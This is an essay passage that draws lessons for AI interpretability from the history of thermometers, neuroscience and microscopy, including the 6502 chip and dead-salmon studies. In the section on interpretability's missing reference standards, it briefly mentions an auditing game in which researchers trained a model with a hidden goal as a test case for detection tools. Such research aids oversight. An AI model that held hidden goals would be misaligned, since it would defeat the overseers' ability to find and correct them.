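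They had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the reasoning was still circular. Later physicists dealt with this by repeating the correction. Suppose an air thermometer reads 100 and should read higher by 1% of the true temperature. The true temperature is still unknown, so the first correction adds 1% of 100, which gives 101. The second adds 1% of 101 to the original 100, which gives 101.01, and the third changes only the fourth decimal place. The results converge even though the starting value was wrong. If the corrections had grown with each round, the physicists would have learned that something was wrong with their assumptions.

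Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. For temperature, the first standard was touch, since people can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice. Early instruments had to agree with such judgements most of the time before anyone would trust them over touch in a doubtful case.

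The thermometer may not be typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists usually accept a law long before they can measure well enough to test it. When Dalton proposed that elements combine in whole-number proportions, some of the best measurements didn't fit his proposal, and chemists improved their methods by assuming he was right. If Kuhn is right, measurement alone may take a long time to produce a theory.

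### Did the first thermometers change the idea of temperature?

Historians disagree about what the early instruments contributed. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that people could not have formed the concept of temperature without thermometers. Metal left outside on a winter night feels colder than wood at the same temperature, because touch also depends on other things, such as how fast a material conducts heat. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, though it feels colder. Norsen thinks people first assumed that thermometers measured felt warmth, and learned from puzzles like this one that they measured something else.

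*History of 'temperature'* (2020), a paper in *Annals of Science*, traces what people meant by the word and finds that the invention of the thermometer had little effect on the concept. Fahrenheit's reliable thermometer, which came about a century later, had much more effect, as did Thomson's effort to turn the degree into a proper unit. In 1753 the *Pennsylvania Gazette* still wrote that "the liquor in the thermometer rose thirty degrees", where a newspaper today would say that the temperature rose.

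Norsen and the 2020 paper rely on different evidence, and people can notice a distinction before they have a settled word for it. But if the later paper is right, a dependable instrument did more to clarify the concept than a new one. By the same reasoning, the invention of SAEs would not be enough to settle what a feature is.

### A thermometer for networks

The forum post *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* applies this history to interpretability. It credits the thermometer with producing a single number that means the same thing to everyone and reliably predicts what will happen elsewhere. For example, when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm up. An equivalent instrument for networks would give researchers a simple reading from part of a network, and that reading would predict behaviour in many situations.

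The post contrasts this with a popular proposal to train a model to imitate people's written explanations of parts of a network. That would be like training a model on people's reports of how hot things feel so that it can produce more reports. The hard part of inventing the thermometer was noticing a dependable pattern in nature, and training a model to imitate explanations skips that step.

One commenter doubted the analogy because physicists have laws about temperature and weight, but nobody has comparable laws for something like alignment. The post's author replied that researchers need not measure alignment itself, and that they have to discover which quantities are natural to measure. Another commenter argued that human reports are the right measure when the property exists in people's heads. Human reports do seem right for judging whether an explanation is understandable, but not whether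 it is true of the network.

Researchers can already apply Regnault's test to SAEs. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same units if they are measuring something definite, but Paulo and Belrose found that two such SAEs shared only 30% of their units. That is much worse than the disagreement that led Regnault to give up mercury thermometers at high temperatures. Ordinary neurons pass the test automatically, but two broken thermometers that always read 20 degrees would pass too, so the test can only rule instruments out.

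Interpretability has no obvious equivalent of feeling by hand that steam is hotter than ice, because nobody can sense which features a model has. The nearest substitute is to plant something in a model and see whether a tool finds it, as in the auditing game, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal. Such models could serve as fixed points, but they may be as sensitive to how they are prepared as boiling water is. Water in an iron pot boils more predictably than airless water in a glass flask, and a goal planted with suspicious documents could similarly be much easier to find than one that a model acquired by accident.

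The biggest difference between thermometry and interpretability is that temperature turned out to be simple. A single number for each object is enough to predict which way heat will flow between any two, but neural networks may not have a comparable property.

### A chip with no secrets

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily tell whether their methods would find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understood completely. It was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's early game console.

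Other enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. They used this map to build a simulator that reproduces the voltage on every wire. The simulator was accurate enough to run real games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

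The researchers knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. One of those parts adds numbers. It is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

An analysis of the chip's wiring sorted its transistors into several types. Some of these types matched real roles, such as storing information, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the analysis did not reveal the levels of organisation that a student would describe.

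Jonas and Kording then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and one game may happen to need a job that the others don't. A neuroscientist who studied the chip like a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

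Jonas and Kording also examined how the chip's individual transistors responded and how their activity varied together, and they analyzed recordings of the whole device. These methods revealed interesting structure but did not show how the chip processes information. They recommend testing methods on complex artificial systems before trusting them on brains.

They were writing about neuroscience, but the result also matters for AI because they had as much access to the chip as anyone has to a neural network. They could read every value, repeat any run exactly and remove any part, and this was still not enough to understand the chip. That should temper the expectation that networks will be easier to understand than brains because everything inside them is visible.

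The study counts against some methods more than others. Whether a game starts is a crude measure, and a game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say the removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can nearly do that, for instance by giving a model repeated random tokens, on which it can do little except induction. They can also swap activations between two carefully matched inputs to test a specific hypothesis about what information a part carries. The *Donkey Kong* transistor is a good reason to be cautious about ablating parts and watching a broad behaviour, but it doesn't show that these more targeted experiments would fail.

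### Behaviour first

In the same year, Krakauer and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that new tools for recording and controlling neurons had drawn attention away from careful study of animal behavior. Knowing that some neurons are necessary for an action doesn't reveal what the animal is working out. They repeated David Marr's remark that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

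Research on hearing shows how a theory of the task can help. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that an animal could locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, using nerve fibres that delay the signal by different amounts. Decades later, neuroscientists found such an arrangement in the barn owl. If they had not known what to look for, they might have recorded from the same cells for years without recognising the arrangement.

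He and colleagues make much the same complaint about interpretability, saying that its researchers neglect the question of what a network computes. In one way the problem is easier to fix for AI, since researchers can test a model's behaviour on millions of inputs. But predicting text is a much less specific task than locating a mouse in the dark. It includes arithmetic, translation and conversation, so knowing that a model predicts text hardly narrows the search for its algorithm.

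### The worm's missing numbers

The worm *C. elegans* is the usual example of a wiring diagram that did not bring understanding. White and colleagues published a map of its 302 neurons in 1986. Chalfie and colleagues had already used the wiring, along with experiments that destroyed single neurons, to work out which cells make the worm back away from a light touch. But nobody could use the map to predict the worm's behaviour in general, and biologists are still working on this four decades later.

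One reason is that the map showed which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't connect to.

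He and colleagues use the worm as a warning about AI, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. AI researchers start with information the worm's mapmakers lacked, because a network's weights include the strength and sign of every connection, and the network has no hidden chemicals. The chip is the better warning, because Jonas and Kording had equally complete information about it.

### A dead salmon and 70 teams

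Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. A standard analysis identified a small region of its brain as active.

The activity appeared because the software divides a scan into thousands of tiny volumes and tests each one separately. With 8,000 volumes and a threshold that noise passes once in 1,000 tries, about eight will look active by chance, even in a dead brain. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the activity disappeared. This correction was already well known in 2009, but many published studies had skipped it. Neuroscientists had a criterion but did not always apply it, much as the mechanistic interpretability community overlooked earlier lessons about probes.

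*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the salmon example to argue for comparisons with random networks. The analogy is imperfect because a random network passes on information about its input, whereas the salmon was not processing the photographs, so every active spot was noise. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove an SAE unit like the one for "serendipitous", so AI researchers need a random network as a control.

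A larger study tested how much fMRI results depend on the people who analyse them. The data, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, came from 108 people who decided whether to accept gambles. The organisers gave the data to 70 teams and asked each the same nine yes-or-no questions about whether a brain region was active. According to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, no two teams analysed the data the same way. In the results, published in 2020, the teams disagreed substantially on most of the questions.

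*Go Figure* objects that the many people who cite the study as proof that brain imaging is unreliable ignore half the result. Before applying a threshold, each team had a map showing the strength of the evidence at every point in the brain, and a large group of teams had very similar maps. Suppose two teams calculate strengths of 3.0 and 3.2 for the same region, and both require at least 3.1. The first will answer no and the second yes, although they found almost the same thing.

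Some disagreements in interpretability may have the same cause. To report a circuit, researchers usually rank a network's parts by importance and cut the list off somewhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* found that a circuit can depend heavily on which defensible choices researchers make. It would help to know how much of this variation remains when they compare the full rankings. If the rankings mostly agree, the variation comes largely from the cut-offs, and researchers could reduce it by publishing every part's score. If the rankings also differ widely, the cut-offs are not the main problem. Even perfectly recorded data would not by itself make analysts agree, since the 70 teams disagreed while working from the same files.

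### Why the microscope did so well

The microscope is the best argument for using an instrument before anyone has a theory. In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke reported that a thin slice of cork was full of little compartments, like a honeycomb, and called them cells. A decade later Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described tiny animals in drops of water. Neither had a theory that predicted what he saw, and Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann did not propose that all plants and animals consist of cells until the late 1830s.

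Hooke's readers had some reason to trust the microscope. His book begins with the point of a needle and the edge of a razor, familiar objects that he could also examine with the naked eye. Leeuwenhoek's claims were harder to believe, and members of the Royal Society were sceptical until Hooke managed to see the animals himself in 1677.

Microscopes also misled people. In the early 19th century, several researchers reported that animal tissues were made of tiny globules. In 1827, Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister examined tissues with a lens that Lister had corrected for distortion and saw no globules. Agreement between observers had not revealed the error, because everyone who used the older lenses could see the globules.

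In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compare interpretability with early microscopy and model their three claims about features and circuits on three claims that Schwann made about cells. They note that Schwann was badly wrong about how cells form. This is a sensible use of history because it allows for an observation to be real even if its explanation is mistaken, as may have happened with the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

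The comparison with the microscope fails because a person can look at a needle with and without one, but nobody can look at a feature without some interpretability tool. Researchers have to check one tool against another, or against what happens when they change the network, so their position is closer to Regnault's than to Hooke's.

### Perfect copies of something that keeps changing

Early instruments were most useful when people could detect the instruments' errors without already having the right theory. Regnault could compare two thermometers, and Hodgkin and Lister could change the lens. De Luc's mixtures were less helpful because checking them required the knowledge they were meant to provide. The *Donkey Kong* transistor would have fooled a neuroscientist because revealing the error took an engineer's knowledge of the chip, which the experiment didn't provide.

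By this standard, networks are excellent to study. De Luc needed four weeks to prepare one flask, while an AI researcher can run a model thousands of times in identical conditions, change one number and run it again. Researchers can also build controls that no biologist could have, such as a copy of a network with random weights, or two copies with a known fact added to only one. If researchers test their explanations, they should be able to expose false ones more easily in a network than in a brain.

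The disadvantage for interpretability is that its subject changes quickly. Water boiled in the same way for Halley as for Kelvin, so each generation could improve on the last one's measurements. AI companies replace their leading models every few months and sometimes change the design as well. Researchers can keep studying an old open model, as they still do with GPT-2 from 2019, and correct their methods as many times as they like, but they risk developing methods that work very well only on that model.

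How serious this is depends on what carries over from one model to the next. Induction heads appear in many different models, so at least some findings do. Tests carry over more easily. Regnault checked whether two instruments agreed when they should, and the same check applied to mercury, air and every gas anyone tried later. Researchers can apply it to their tools on a new model the day it comes out. SAE units from an old model may be useless by then, but researchers can reuse the design of the experiment with two random seeds.
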